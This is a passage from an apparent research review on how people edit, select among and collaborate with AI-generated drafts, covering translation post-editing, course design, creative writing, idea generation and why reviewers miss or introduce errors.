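One garbled sentence in the sports story was about an American goalkeeper named Keller. One student worked out that the next match, against Colombia, would probably be the last of the tournament for Keller and the US team. Another wrote that both teams were likely to end up in the tournament as "the final performance". General knowledge could help with a sentence like this because all the pieces were there, in the wrong order. But the students had no way to recover the name of a man called Johndroe, because the machine had turned it into "Strong zhuo" and the right name appeared nowhere in the draft.

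Knowing the source language did not guarantee accuracy either. One professional changed Mumbai's two-day rainfall from 243 millimetres to 243 centimetres, or almost two and a half metres, which should look suspicious to anyone who pictures it. Some students also had trouble with the number.

Schwartz (2014), in *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, tested subject knowledge more directly. One English speaker who was an expert in the subject but knew no French edited machine translations of a French scientific article. For each of 241 segments, mostly sentences, the editor could use or combine the output of three systems, and then had to mark the result as safe to use or as needing a check by someone who knew both languages.

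The editor was confident about 209 of the segments, and a bilingual judge found 202 of those completely correct. Four of the other seven had minor faults. Two of the remaining three were in badly formed English and also misrepresented the French. The last left out a clause but read perfectly well, so the editor could not have noticed the omission from the English alone.

This result is far better than the Edinburgh students' result, but French is closer to English than Arabic or Chinese is, and the judge used a different standard. The result also comes from one editor working on one article. Nobody rated the raw translations, so some of the 202 segments may have been correct before editing.

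Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien (2013), in *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content*, did rate the raw output. They recruited four German and four French speakers from the support forums for Norton, a brand of security software. The volunteers knew the products but were not translators. They edited machine translations of English forum posts, sometimes with the English beside them and sometimes without. The table compares how faithful the edited segments and the raw translation were to the English.

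| Target language | English text | More faithful | Unchanged | Less faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Hidden | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| German | Shown | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| French | Hidden | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| French | Shown | 64% | 25% | 11% |

Fluency improved in 63 to 70 per cent of the segments, whether or not the editors could see the English original. For the German editors, seeing it helped more with meaning. One machine translation had turned "Thats what I was after" into a German fragment without a verb. An editor who couldn't see the English changed it to a sentence meaning "That's what I thought at least". The translation's fluency score rose from 1 to 4, but its faithfulness score fell from 1 to 0, both on scales from 0 to 4.

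The "less faithful" column includes segments that were already wrong, so it doesn't measure how often editors spoiled a correct one. Its figures may also be too high, because the paper's breakdown by person shows the German editors making between 6 and 15 per cent of segments less faithful, which doesn't match the totals of 28 and 20 per cent. Two of the researchers rated the segments and knew which version was which. The editors also worked on different posts with and without the English. Mitchell and colleagues call the study a pilot, and it is too small to show more than a tendency.

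Subject knowledge helped these editors choose the right term and untangle confused sentences, but it didn't let them recover a name or clause that the machine had lost. A fluent editor could hide the loss by writing something plausible. Similarly, a cook correcting a garbled recipe for a dish she has never eaten can make it edible but can't be sure which spice is missing.

### Subject experts and course designers

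Designing a course takes knowledge of the subject and of how people learn. Philippa Hardman, who trains professional course designers, has compared designs by people with and without AI. According to a summary by Downes (2025), an expert with AI produced the best result, a novice with AI came second and a human without AI came last. Respondents tended to credit the expert with the features they valued most, even when AI had produced them.

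The summary omits the sample size, the scores, and whether the human who worked alone was an expert or a novice. The ranking would be striking if that person was an expert, because AI would have lifted a novice above a professional, but much less surprising if they were a novice. This is practitioner evidence, useful mainly for what it shows about misplaced credit. People who believe the good parts of a design came from the expert will overestimate what the expert's revision added.

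In a follow-up, *AI Can Build Your Course, but Can it Design the Learning?*, Hardman (2026) looked at what a subject expert would get from a model without a designer's help. She gave four models (ChatGPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Copilot and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the drug company GSK's procedure for reporting misconduct. Using a prompt modelled on the way non-designers write theirs, she asked for a short online course for new employees. She scored the results on 36 criteria, of which 22 covered design craft, such as whether the practice questions matched the objectives, and 14 covered judgement, such as whether anyone had established what problem the course should solve.

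The models scored between 9 and 77 per cent for craft, but the highest score for judgement was 36 per cent, by Claude Sonnet 5. None of the models asked whether a course was the right answer. Hardman argues that employees who don't report misconduct are more likely to be afraid of retaliation than ignorant of the procedure, and that a quiz won't make them less afraid. Similarly, Hank, the Dutch editor, would first ask a client whether to send the letter at all.

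Three of the courses also misrepresented employees' duties or rights. GSK's procedure requires every employee to report suspected fraud to two named offices, but Claude Sonnet 5 left this out, treating it as a matter for specific functions. Gemini kept employees' right to go over a manager's head when the manager is implicated, but omitted the same right when a report has led to nothing. Copilot wrote an exercise about a fraud report but left the required office out of the possible answers.

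Hardman thinks a subject expert would approve courses like these because the expert would check whether the statements in them are true, and most are. To find omissions, the reviewer has to go through the source and check that each requirement appears in the course. This advice is sensible, but Hardman had no subject experts revise the courses, and a compliance officer who knew the procedure well might notice a missing duty at once. She was also the only scorer, used her own checklist on one document, and sells training to the profession whose value she was defending.

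### When the model is more accurate than its reviewers

More skill is not always an advantage. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, including experienced tutors, to judge whether tutors had praised students correctly. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4, which were up to 88 per cent accurate, to give advice on each case. People with the model's advice did better than people alone but worse than the model alone.

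The non-tutors followed the advice more consistently, which raised their accuracy, while the experienced tutors often overruled correct advice. Some versions of the model explained their advice in words, which made people more likely to follow it whether it was right or wrong. Other versions highlighted the relevant part of the response, which didn't have this effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both took extra time.

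Overruling an accurate model tends to add more errors than it removes. Suppose the model is right in 88 of 100 cases. A tutor who overrules a tenth of the correct judgements loses about nine of them, and so has to catch at least nine of the 12 wrong ones to come out ahead. Few reviewers can spot errors that reliably. The non-tutors' habit of agreeing works only while the model is usually right, because they would have followed a bad model in much the same way.

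The tutors departed too readily from good advice, whereas the advertising experts kept too much of a weak draft. The tutoring result may not carry over to editing, because the tutors only chose between two labels and could not add anything of their own. An expert who revises a lesson plan can contribute knowledge of the class.

### Experts and lay readers as judges

Comparisons between experts and lay people also depend on who does the judging. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had both groups judge the same prose. Writers trained at leading US creative writing programmes and three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated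 general readers compared human and machine excerpts in pairs, without knowing which was which.

The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT, meaning that they gave it further training, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. They report the results as odds ratios. If the machine's excerpt wins a share *p* of the pairs, its odds of winning are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the human excerpt's are (1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the first by the second gives

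odds ratio = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]²

For the quality of prompted text, the expert readers' odds ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as a preference of up to eight to one for human writing. That ratio corresponds to a *p* of about 0.27, so the human excerpt won nearly three times as often as the machine's. The formula also reproduces the paper's win rates for the fine-tuned models. The table shows the approximate share of pairs that the machine's excerpt won.

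| Machine text | Criterion | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Quality of writing | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted only | Likeness to the author | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Quality of writing | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned | Likeness to the author | 74% | 80% |

Experts and lay readers disagreed about whether human writing was better than text from a prompted model. Both groups preferred the model's text to human writing once the model had been fine-tuned, lay readers by a wider margin.

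The change seems to come partly from the loss of typical features of AI writing. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, expert readers were much less likely to choose those that the program scored as more machine-like, but general readers were not. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of this effect on experts, and almost none of it after fine-tuning.

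The expert readers had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own. Any bias this created towards writers with similar training can't be the main reason they disliked the prompted text, because they later preferred the fine-tuned excerpts to their colleagues' work. They apparently objected to particular features of the prompted text.

Only writers judged LAMP's edited paragraphs, and general readers might have seen less improvement in them. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not include any edited machine text in their study, so nobody knows whether removing clichés would please general readers or only other writers.

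The general readers also disagreed among themselves. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.08 for the quality of the prompted excerpts, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Some of these paid online participants may have clicked carelessly, but their overall preference for the machine's writing was too consistent to be an accident. The researchers attributed the low agreement to varied tastes. If so, a 57 per cent majority is a poor guide to what any one reader will like.

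### Whose taste should decide a dinner or a story?

Whose judgment matters more depends on who will read the story or eat the dinner. If a parent asks a model for a bedtime story, the child's opinion matters most, and a novelist's complaint about a cliché is irrelevant. A magazine editor has more reason to listen to other experts, because the magazine has many readers and some of them have read a great deal.

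Experts may also notice problems that would bother ordinary readers only later. A word like "unspoken" does no harm in one paragraph, but LAMP's writers saw it repeatedly. A general reader who sees only a few short excerpts won't tire of it. On this view, an expert's dislike is partly a prediction about what readers will eventually find dull. That prediction could be wrong, since experts' taste may also reflect fashions in writing programmes. Researchers could test it by giving general readers machine-written fiction for several weeks.

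Most of these experiments collected little feedback from the intended audience. IG's executives graded the articles, but the customers who read the website did not. Hardman scored the courses herself, and no new employees took them. Chen and Chan came closest by counting clicks on advertisements, though audience response is harder to count for a household task such as cooking dinner.

Guests are the best judges of whether they enjoy the food, and a chef who finds their favourite dish vulgar has no right to overrule them. But a dinner also has to be safe, and the barbecue sauce in the opening example contains fish however much the six guests like it.

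## Does it matter when and how the person steps in?

Most of the people described so far received a finished draft and corrected it. But a cook could also plan the dinner with the model from the start, choose one menu out of ten, or make the dishes and report how they turned out. Researchers have compared some of these roles, mostly with poems, stories and product ideas. People who edited a finished draft often did no better than people who worked without a model, and sometimes did worse. Choosing among several drafts has worked better, although the evidence comes mainly from very short poems.

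### Editing a poem or writing it together

McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys (2024), in *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration*, ran two experiments on writing poetry. In the first, some people wrote a poem alone, while others edited one written by an AI system, using tools built for the study. Those who wrote alone were more creative. In the second experiment, this difference disappeared when people wrote the poem together with the AI instead of editing its draft.

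*The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students* (Hwang and Wu, 2025) reports figures for a comparison that matches the second experiment. Experts rated the co-creators' creativity at 14.70 on average and the editors' at 12.53. The co-creators also scored higher on creative self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to do creative work (4.62 against 3.74).

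McGuire and colleagues believe this confidence explains part of the difference. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much the role changes a person's confidence and how much confidence changes the score among people in the same role. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the role's effect that is due to confidence. Hwang and Wu report it as 0.78, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.68. If that is in the same units as the scores, confidence accounts for about a third of the 2.17-point gap, but the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 77 per cent.

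The analysis can't prove that confidence improved the poems. The researchers could assign people a role but not a level of confidence, and someone whose poem is going well is likely to feel more confident.

In their second poetry experiment, McGuire and colleagues found that co-creation removed a loss. This doesn't show that co-creators beat people writing alone, so McGuire and colleagues' conclusion that people have to be co-creators to get the benefits of generative AI goes further than the result.

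### Taking turns on a story

*Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students* reports a randomised trial in which 112 students wrote a story in two stages. The AI contributed first in one group, after the student in another, and in parallel with the student in a third, while a fourth group had no AI. Ten trained raters and an AI model scored the stories for creativity.

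Both groups that took turns with the AI wrote less creative stories than the students who worked alone. Working in parallel brought no improvement. None of the arrangements raised the students' confidence in their own creativity.

The harm when the AI came second is the more surprising result, because students who wrote first had no machine draft to anchor their opening. Perhaps the AI's additions were duller than what students would have written next, or perhaps students put less effort into an opening they expected the AI to continue.

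With four groups of about 28 students, a trial like this can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation or more. It detected the losses from taking turns but could easily have missed a modest benefit from working in parallel.

### Questions, suggestions and rewrites

A much larger experiment varied what the model did with a person's idea. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, analysed ideas from 486 people in the UK for new uses of car features such as cameras, sensors and lights. One group worked without a model. The others used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in one of four ways:

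- **Rewrite:** the participant wrote an idea of up to ten words, the model developed it, and the participant could then revise the result.
- **Suggestions:** the model offered three alternative ideas and later three ways to develop the chosen one, but the participant did the rewriting.
- **Questions:** the model offered alternatives based on analogies with other fields, then asked questions to help the participant develop one of them.
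- **Ordinary chat:** the participant could use the model in any way, including copying its answer.

Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated each idea for originality and usefulness. A program measured diversity by comparing each idea's meaning with the average of the others in its group. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own, from 1 to 7, and how mentally demanding the work was, from 0 to 100.

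| Help from the model | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Rewrite | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |

Only the questions and the rewrite produced significantly better ideas than working without a model, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. The rewrite took the least effort, but it made the ideas more alike, and people felt less ownership of them than when the model asked questions.

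The researchers examined 20 conversations from each group with a model. In the rewrite group, 90 per cent of the sampled participants accepted the model's version without adding anything, so the score of 3.11 mostly reflects what GPT-4.1 can make of a ten-word idea. All the sampled participants in the question group developed their ideas substantially. One, who had proposed using car cameras for video calls, turned the idea into a personal security system after the model mentioned that the cameras could work in low light and infrared.

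Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with 640 people, who were asked to invent a product for university students costing less than £40. Students rated the ideas. Answering questions and getting a single rewrite from the model both improved quality again, this time by almost the same amount, about half a standard deviation each. People who answered questions again felt more ownership than people whose idea the model had rewritten.

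The diversity results were less consistent. Suggestions made people's ideas more alike in the first experiment, but in the second they produced much more varied ideas than the single rewrite did. A new multi-step version of the rewrite didn't differ significantly from the questions in diversity. The students were also no keener to buy products from the single rewrite than products people had invented without a model. The average purchase-intent ratings were 2.24 and 2.34 respectively, although the paper's discussion credits the rewrite with higher purchase intent.

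How much diversity matters depends on the use. A family's dinner is no worse if the neighbours eat the same thing, but a magazine that publishes fifty reader recipes has a problem if they are all similar.

### Where the experiments agree

The experiments had conflicting results on whether a machine's version is better than one a person produced alone. Poems were less creative when people edited a machine's draft than when they wrote alone, but product ideas were better when people accepted a machine's rewrite. The tasks may explain much of this difference, because a product idea benefits from a clear explanation of how it would work, which a model can add in seconds, while a poem gains less from being explained.

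The studies agree more about how the timing and form of a person's involvement affect that person. People who edited machine-written poems had less confidence in their own creativity than people who co-created poems with the machine. Similarly, people whose ideas the model had rewritten felt less like the author than those who had answered its questions. The story trial and the product experiments also suggest that merely having a model available does not help much. Students who worked in parallel with an AI showed no measurable gain, and neither did people with an ordinary chat window.

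Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, did find a benefit from an ordinary chat window. In their laboratory in Venice, 360 people, mostly students, wrote about 150 words on what they would create if they could make things with their thoughts. Some could consult a model that the paper calls ChatGPT-4.2. Access raised creativity scores, but people who had access and didn't use it did no better than people without it. Scores rose with the number of queries up to about eight, then fell.

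Participants chose how often to query the model, so aiming for eight queries won't necessarily produce good writing. Someone who sends 15 queries may already be struggling. Asking the model for an idea helped mainly because people who asked then used more of its wording. The raters were Italian speakers recruited online, not writers. Expert raters might have rewarded the borrowed wording less, since experts in the comparison of literary excerpts judged prompted machine prose more harshly than general readers did.

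*The Hidden Cost of Human-First Collaboration* disputes the common advice to think first and consult the model afterwards, citing anchoring as a problem when people elaborate an idea. The objection is reasonable, since people can be as attached to their own first idea as to a machine's. The students who wrote before the AI did also show that going first doesn't guarantee a better story.

### Who has the last word

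*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) compared texts that a person or a model wrote alone with texts that one drafted and the other finished, in both orders. Ten professional content creators from a large consulting firm wrote advertisements for five products, such as an air fryer, and messages for five campaigns, such as one for washing hands more often. Each text had to be under 100 words. Each professional did one task alone and then another with a draft from ChatGPT-4, which they could edit or use as inspiration. ChatGPT-4 did every task both alone and with a professional's text to work from.

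The researchers then had 1,203 people rate the texts online. The table shows the results for raters who did not know how the texts were produced. The dollar figures are what raters would pay to use a text, converted from the averaged logarithms in the paper.

| Who wrote first | Who finished | Satisfaction (1 to 7) | Would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Same professional | 4.93 | $100 |
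| ChatGPT-4 | Professional | 4.95 | $99 |
| ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-4 | 5.29 | $125 |
| Professional | ChatGPT-4 | 5.23 | $128 |

Ratings depended almost entirely on who finished the text. When professionals revised drafts, raters' scores fell from 5.29 to 4.95. Seeing a professional's version neither raised nor lowered ChatGPT-4's scores.

The gap between the two mixed orders was smaller for products than for campaigns. Zhang and Gosline think this is because the professionals kept more of the machine's text when it mostly described the product. In the ghostwriter experiment, by contrast, staying close to the machine's draft seems to have hurt the experts. The measures differ, since Zhang and Gosline asked people to imagine that they were selling the product, but a machine draft did not improve the experts' work in either experiment.

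The result is less certain than the number of raters suggests. Each row of the table covers only ten texts, so hundreds of ratings give a precise average for those texts but are much weaker evidence about others. The professionals always worked alone on their first task and with a draft on their second, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. The raters were also members of the public, and professionals might have judged the texts differently, since LAMP's professional writers had a low opinion of unedited machine prose.

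Some raters knew who had written each text, and they were slightly more satisfied with a text when they knew a professional had written it alone. The difference was 0.09 of a point, only a quarter of the gap between the professionals and ChatGPT-4.

Zhang and Gosline deliberately chose harmless products and uncontroversial campaigns, so the professionals had no dangerous errors to catch. Their study therefore doesn't show that a model should have the final say on a dinner for a guest with an allergy. If the guest is allergic to anchovies, an editor who removes them improves the menu, even if the edits make the prose a little worse.

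### Picking a poem from the pile

Selection requires less of a person than editing, because the person only has to recognise good work. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, studied selection using GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than any current chatbot. They had it write several continuations of the opening lines of human poems. In their second study, which compared the machine's poems with poems by professional poets, they either picked the best machine poem themselves or took one at random.

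Judges could earn money by telling the machine's poem from the human one. They did so reliably when the machine's poem was chosen at random, but not when the researchers had picked it. The payment matters because judges in earlier, similar tests may not have tried very hard.

Picking seems to have had less effect on how much people liked the poems. Across the two studies, which had 830 participants in total, people slightly preferred the human poems whether or not they knew which poems were human. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, describes the difference between picked and random poems as small, both in quality ratings and in how easily people identified them. This is compatible with the guessing test, because judges can do slightly better than chance on one set of poems and no better than chance on another even if the sets differ very little.

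Poems by later models could pass as human without a person picking the best ones. According to *GPT Poetry*, Porter and Machery used unselected poems that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. Readers did slightly worse than chance at guessing whether a person or the machine had written a poem, and they tended to prefer the machine's poems.

The clearest evidence that picking from a machine's output improves quality comes from haiku. Kyoto University's *Basho in the machine* (2022) reports that 385 people rated three sets of haiku: 20 that people had picked from a machine's output, 20 unpicked ones from the same machine, and a set by professional poets. The picked haiku averaged 4.56, the poets' 4.15 and the unpicked ones 4.14, according to Jiji Press' *AIとの共作、プロ上回る 俳句評価で実験* (2022).

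The university's Japanese announcement, *人間とAI のコラボレーションは、より創造的なアートにつながる* (2022), describes how haiku were selected from the output of AI Issa-kun, a program developed at Hokkaido University. Three people who took no further part in the study rated the program's haiku, and the ones they liked best became the picked set. The researchers drew the other machine haiku at random. Nobody edited the haiku, so the only human contribution was a few ratings.

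The gap of 0.42 between picked and unpicked haiku is a fair measure of what the picking added. The comparison with the poets is less fair, because the three raters had no chance to pick their favourites from the poets' haiku. Those haiku came from a published almanac of seasonal verse, so an editor had presumably chosen them once, but the poets might still have scored higher if the raters had also picked from them.

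The people who picked the poems were amateurs, like most of the 385 judges. They probably succeeded partly because they shared the judges' taste, and a haiku master might have picked poems the judges liked less. A host choosing a menu for friends has a similar advantage over a chef who has never met them.

Participants couldn't tell the machine's haiku from the poets', but they gave lower scores to the ones they believed a machine had written. A similar bias may lead someone choosing among drafts to reject one that seems too machine-like, even if readers would have enjoyed it.

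### Why the best of many drafts can beat a rewrite

A model's drafts vary in quality, and the best of several is usually better than a typical one. If quality follows a bell curve and the drafts are independent, the better of two drafts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The figure rises to 1.16 for the best of five drafts, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty, with each extra draft adding less than the one before.

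No one picks perfectly. Let *r* be the correlation between the chooser's opinion of a draft and its real quality, and *e* the figure above for the number of drafts. If both opinion and quality follow bell curves, then

average gain = *r* × *e* standard deviations

A person whose judgement correlates only moderately with draft quality (*r* = 0.5) gains 0.77 standard deviations in quality on average by picking from ten drafts, which puts the chosen draft above about 78 per cent of the model's ordinary output. An editor who starts from one typical draft would have to improve it by the same amount to do as well.

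Many editors can't improve a draft by rewriting it, because improving a sentence is harder than recognizing a better one. Choosing among drafts also can't introduce an error that wasn't in any of them, such as the barbecue sauce a host added to a chicken dish. For the models trained on LAMP's edits, most of the gain came from selecting among revisions.

The calculation assumes that the drafts differ in substance. When Zhang and Gosline gave ChatGPT-4 the same prompt several times, the answers used different words but had much the same structure and arguments, so picking from ten such answers is more like picking from two or three.

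The travel plans show how far this can reduce the gain. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded on 5.6 per cent of the *TravelPlanner* tasks at the first attempt, and on only slightly more than half with up to 800 attempts. About 12 attempts would have been enough to solve half the tasks if all had been equally hard and every attempt independent (1 − 0.944¹² ≈ 0.50). Flash must have had almost no chance of solving some of the tasks, and choosing among more failed plans doesn't help. It did far better when it rewrote its plans in response to specific faults, so revision can work better than selection when the exact faults have been identified.

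The other assumption is that the chooser can see what matters. Suppose three in ten menus from a model contain hidden fish. A host who picks the most appetising of ten menus still has a 30 per cent chance of serving fish, because *r* is zero for a fault he doesn't notice. He would be less likely to serve fish if he took one menu and checked the labels carefully.

Selection also takes time. A person can read twenty haiku in a few minutes, but comparing twenty itineraries for a week in Japan could take longer than fixing one of them.

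### Baking the cookies

A person can also leave the writing entirely to the machine, carry out its plan and rate the result. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Solnik, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at Google tried this with chocolate chip cookies. A program proposed recipes, cooks baked them, and tasters scored the cookies. The program then used the scores to propose the next recipes. This took 144 rounds of baking.

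The program used Bayesian optimisation rather than a language model. It treated a recipe as a list of quantities, and its only information about food was the scores. From these it estimated how good each untried recipe was likely to be and how uncertain that estimate was. It then proposed a recipe that was either promising or different enough from earlier ones to be informative, and updated its estimates after each new score.

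The cookies earned high ratings, and some had surprising ingredients or proportions. The Pittsburgh recipe included cayenne pepper, and the California recipe had much less sugar than the researchers expected. An editor reading the Pittsburgh recipe might well have crossed out the cayenne as a mistake, but the tasters could judge the cookie itself.

However, people contributed more than scores. Solnik and colleagues stress the value of expert knowledge, which can narrow the search before baking begins. Few households will bake 144 batches. With only three or four, a home baker is better off using a comment such as "too sweet", which indicates what to change, than a score out of seven, which is of little use to an optimiser until it has many of them.

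Feedback in words isn't always enough, since the Upwork agents failed most of their second attempts even with a specialist's comments. A cook can respond to a taster's comment by changing the recipe directly.

### Repairing a pattern on the needles

In 2018 Janelle Shane, who writes about the odd things neural networks produce, trained one on knitting patterns for a project called SkyKnit and shared the results with members of Ravelry, a website for knitters. The patterns looked like knitting instructions but often didn't work as written. The knitters tested and repaired them at the same time, correcting mistakes as they knitted.

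Knitting exposes some errors that reading can miss. If a row calls for more stitches than are on the needle, the knitter runs out and knows something is wrong. She can fix the row before knitting the next one, so errors don't accumulate as they did in Wardle's crochet patterns.

People who supervised the agent planning the trip to Japan had a similar advantage, but the knitters could also change the instructions themselves and had the skill to do it. A beginner who runs out of stitches may assume the mistake is her own.

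When an instruction makes no sense, the knitter has to decide what it could have meant, and two knitters may decide differently. An attractive shawl may therefore owe more to the knitter than to the network. SkyKnit was also a game among enthusiasts who enjoyed the absurd results, not an experiment, so it provides no repair rate and no comparison with patterns that people had corrected in advance.

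Repairing a plan while carrying it out works best when mistakes show up early and are easy to recover from. A knitter can unravel a bad row, and a baker can throw away a batch. But a family that books a hotel an hour from the beach probably won't notice the distance until they arrive, when they may be unable to change the booking.

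## Why do people miss errors, and what helps them?

The family with the distant hotel left a flaw in its plan. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of changing something that was right, as some users did with the alarm in *Plan-Then-Execute*. The two mistakes have different causes, and reducing one can make the other worse, because an editor who looks harder for errors may also rewrite more steps that were already correct.

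### Why flaws stay in a draft

People miss errors partly because they tend to take smooth prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject. This sign is often reliable with human writers, because a cook who has never made a dish is likely to write a muddled recipe for it. But a language model's instructions can be just as smooth when they don't work, as Wardle found with crochet patterns.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little checking because a machine produced it. People can do this without believing that machines are infallible. Checking takes effort every time but helps only when there is an error to find, so someone who has checked ten steps and found nothing wrong is tempted to skip the eleventh.

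In a study by He and colleagues, 13 research-lab staff revised plans drawn as diagrams. Beforehand, they rated their habit of verifying a model's output at 5.3 out of 7 on average. The study took each of them 70 to 171 minutes. They often checked intermediate results early on, but later they tended to accept anything that looked plausible. The researchers attribute this to fatigue and haste. This observation comes from a small study and doesn't show how much checking declined.

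Anchoring, or staying too close to a first version, also makes omissions hard to notice. Someone planning a dinner from scratch has to ask what it needs, but someone with a draft tends to check only whether each line is acceptable. They can easily miss, for example, that the draft lacks a warning about last week's frying oil.

Automation bias depends on the editor knowing or assuming that a machine wrote the draft, whereas anchoring could happen just as easily with a human colleague's draft. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because either can lead an editor to leave a bad line unchanged. The best evidence for anchoring comes from people who could have done better alone, such as the advertising experts who stayed too close to a ghostwriter's copy.

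### Do polished outputs get less scrutiny?

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined how users respond when Claude, the company's AI model, produces something that looks finished. It analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, using another Claude model to record whether each contained any of 11 behaviours. About one in eight conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

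Users gave more direction in those conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning. They also asked for more revisions, and across the whole sample, conversations with revisions were much more likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning. Users who accepted the first answer and left therefore can't explain these decreases.

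In this study, Anthropic examined its own users and used its own model to do the classifying. The users had all exchanged several messages with Claude, and Anthropic says they were probably early adopters. The differences are only correlations. Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished, but also that facts may matter less in tasks such as designing a web page, or that users may do their checking elsewhere. If someone tests a recipe in the kitchen, for example, the chat won't show it. The figures are consistent with the idea that polished work makes people less careful, but they don't establish it.

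### Refining a plan and trusting it

When people ask the model to revise its plan to guard against errors, they may come to trust the plan more without getting any better at telling whether it is right. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* largely lacked calibrated trust, the tendency to trust output when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested this with 30 people recruited through Prolific. Participants read plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers, and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. Each participant saw two plans from each of four planners. One was a classical planner, which searches possible sequences of actions and returns the shortest one that works. The other three used GPT-4o, and the researchers set their accuracy at 50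 per cent.

One version of the GPT-4o planner came with explanations. Another let people refine the plan by choosing one of two lines. GPT-4o then rewrote everything from that line on.

| Planner | Correct plans | Judged correctly, out of 2 | Trust at the end, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 100% | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 50% | 1.76 | Not significantly different from GPT-4o alone |
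| GPT-4o with refinement | 50% | 1.38 | 4.45 |

With refinement, people trusted the planner more but were slightly worse at judging its plans. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study raises the possibility of misplaced trust but does not demonstrate it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revision would correct the plan and so read it less critically.

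The procedure could also explain the gap in trust. The researchers told people whether the plain GPT-4o planner's plan was right before asking for their final rating of it, and learning that a plan had failed would lower anyone's trust. In the refinement session, people had only seen a new version of the plan before giving their final rating.

Explanations significantly improved people's judgement, but the researchers wrote them by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was right. A chatbot that explains its own recipe can't guarantee that its explanation is correct. Even when told whether a plan was right, participants misjudged about one plan in eight. The high score for the classical planner is also less impressive than it looks, because accepting every plan without reading it would have earned a perfect 2.

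### Why people change what was right

A wish for control can lead people to edit plans that need no editing. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports three forecasting experiments on this wish. Participants made predictions for money, such as how well students would do in a test, and had to choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. People often reject an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes.

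Participants were considerably more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they did better as a result. They were about as willing when they could make only very small changes as when they could make larger ones, which suggests that they wanted some say in the result and cared less about how much. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the algorithm was better than they were.

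In these experiments, control was useful because it persuaded people to rely on something better than their own judgement. The limits on their changes also kept any harm small, since moving a forecast by two points can make it at most two points worse. The harm from editing a plan isn't limited in this way. A user who wants to contribute to an agent's plan might delete a step, and if later steps depend on it, the whole errand may fail.

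Most of the people who could edit plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* did so, and one plausible reason is that they wanted control. Some edits were probably attempts to fix an error, and people may also assume that researchers who provide an editing tool expect them to use it.

More editing doesn't necessarily produce a better plan. Participants performed an average of 45 operations with the extra tools that He and colleagues provided for revising the diagrams and 30 without them, in about the same time. They reached the right answer in 64 per cent of tasks with the tools and 71 per cent without them, a gap that could be due to chance.

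Control can be worth having for its own sake, just as people who wrote poems with a machine gained confidence in their creativity. A host who rearranges the menu card because he enjoys it does no harm, but changing a cooking time for the same reason can cause problems.

### InkSync's warnings, searches and audits

The best-tested aid for catching false statements is InkSync, a text editor that Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, built around GPT-4. An ordinary chatbot returns a complete new draft, and the user has to work out what has changed. InkSync marks each suggested change in the user's own text, to accept or dismiss one at a time. It then guards against false information in three steps:

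1. Warn: if a suggestion adds new information, the editor displays a warning beside it. GPT-4 decides whether information is new, which is easier than deciding whether it is true. Its decisions matched a manual check in 97.5 per cent of 200 cases.
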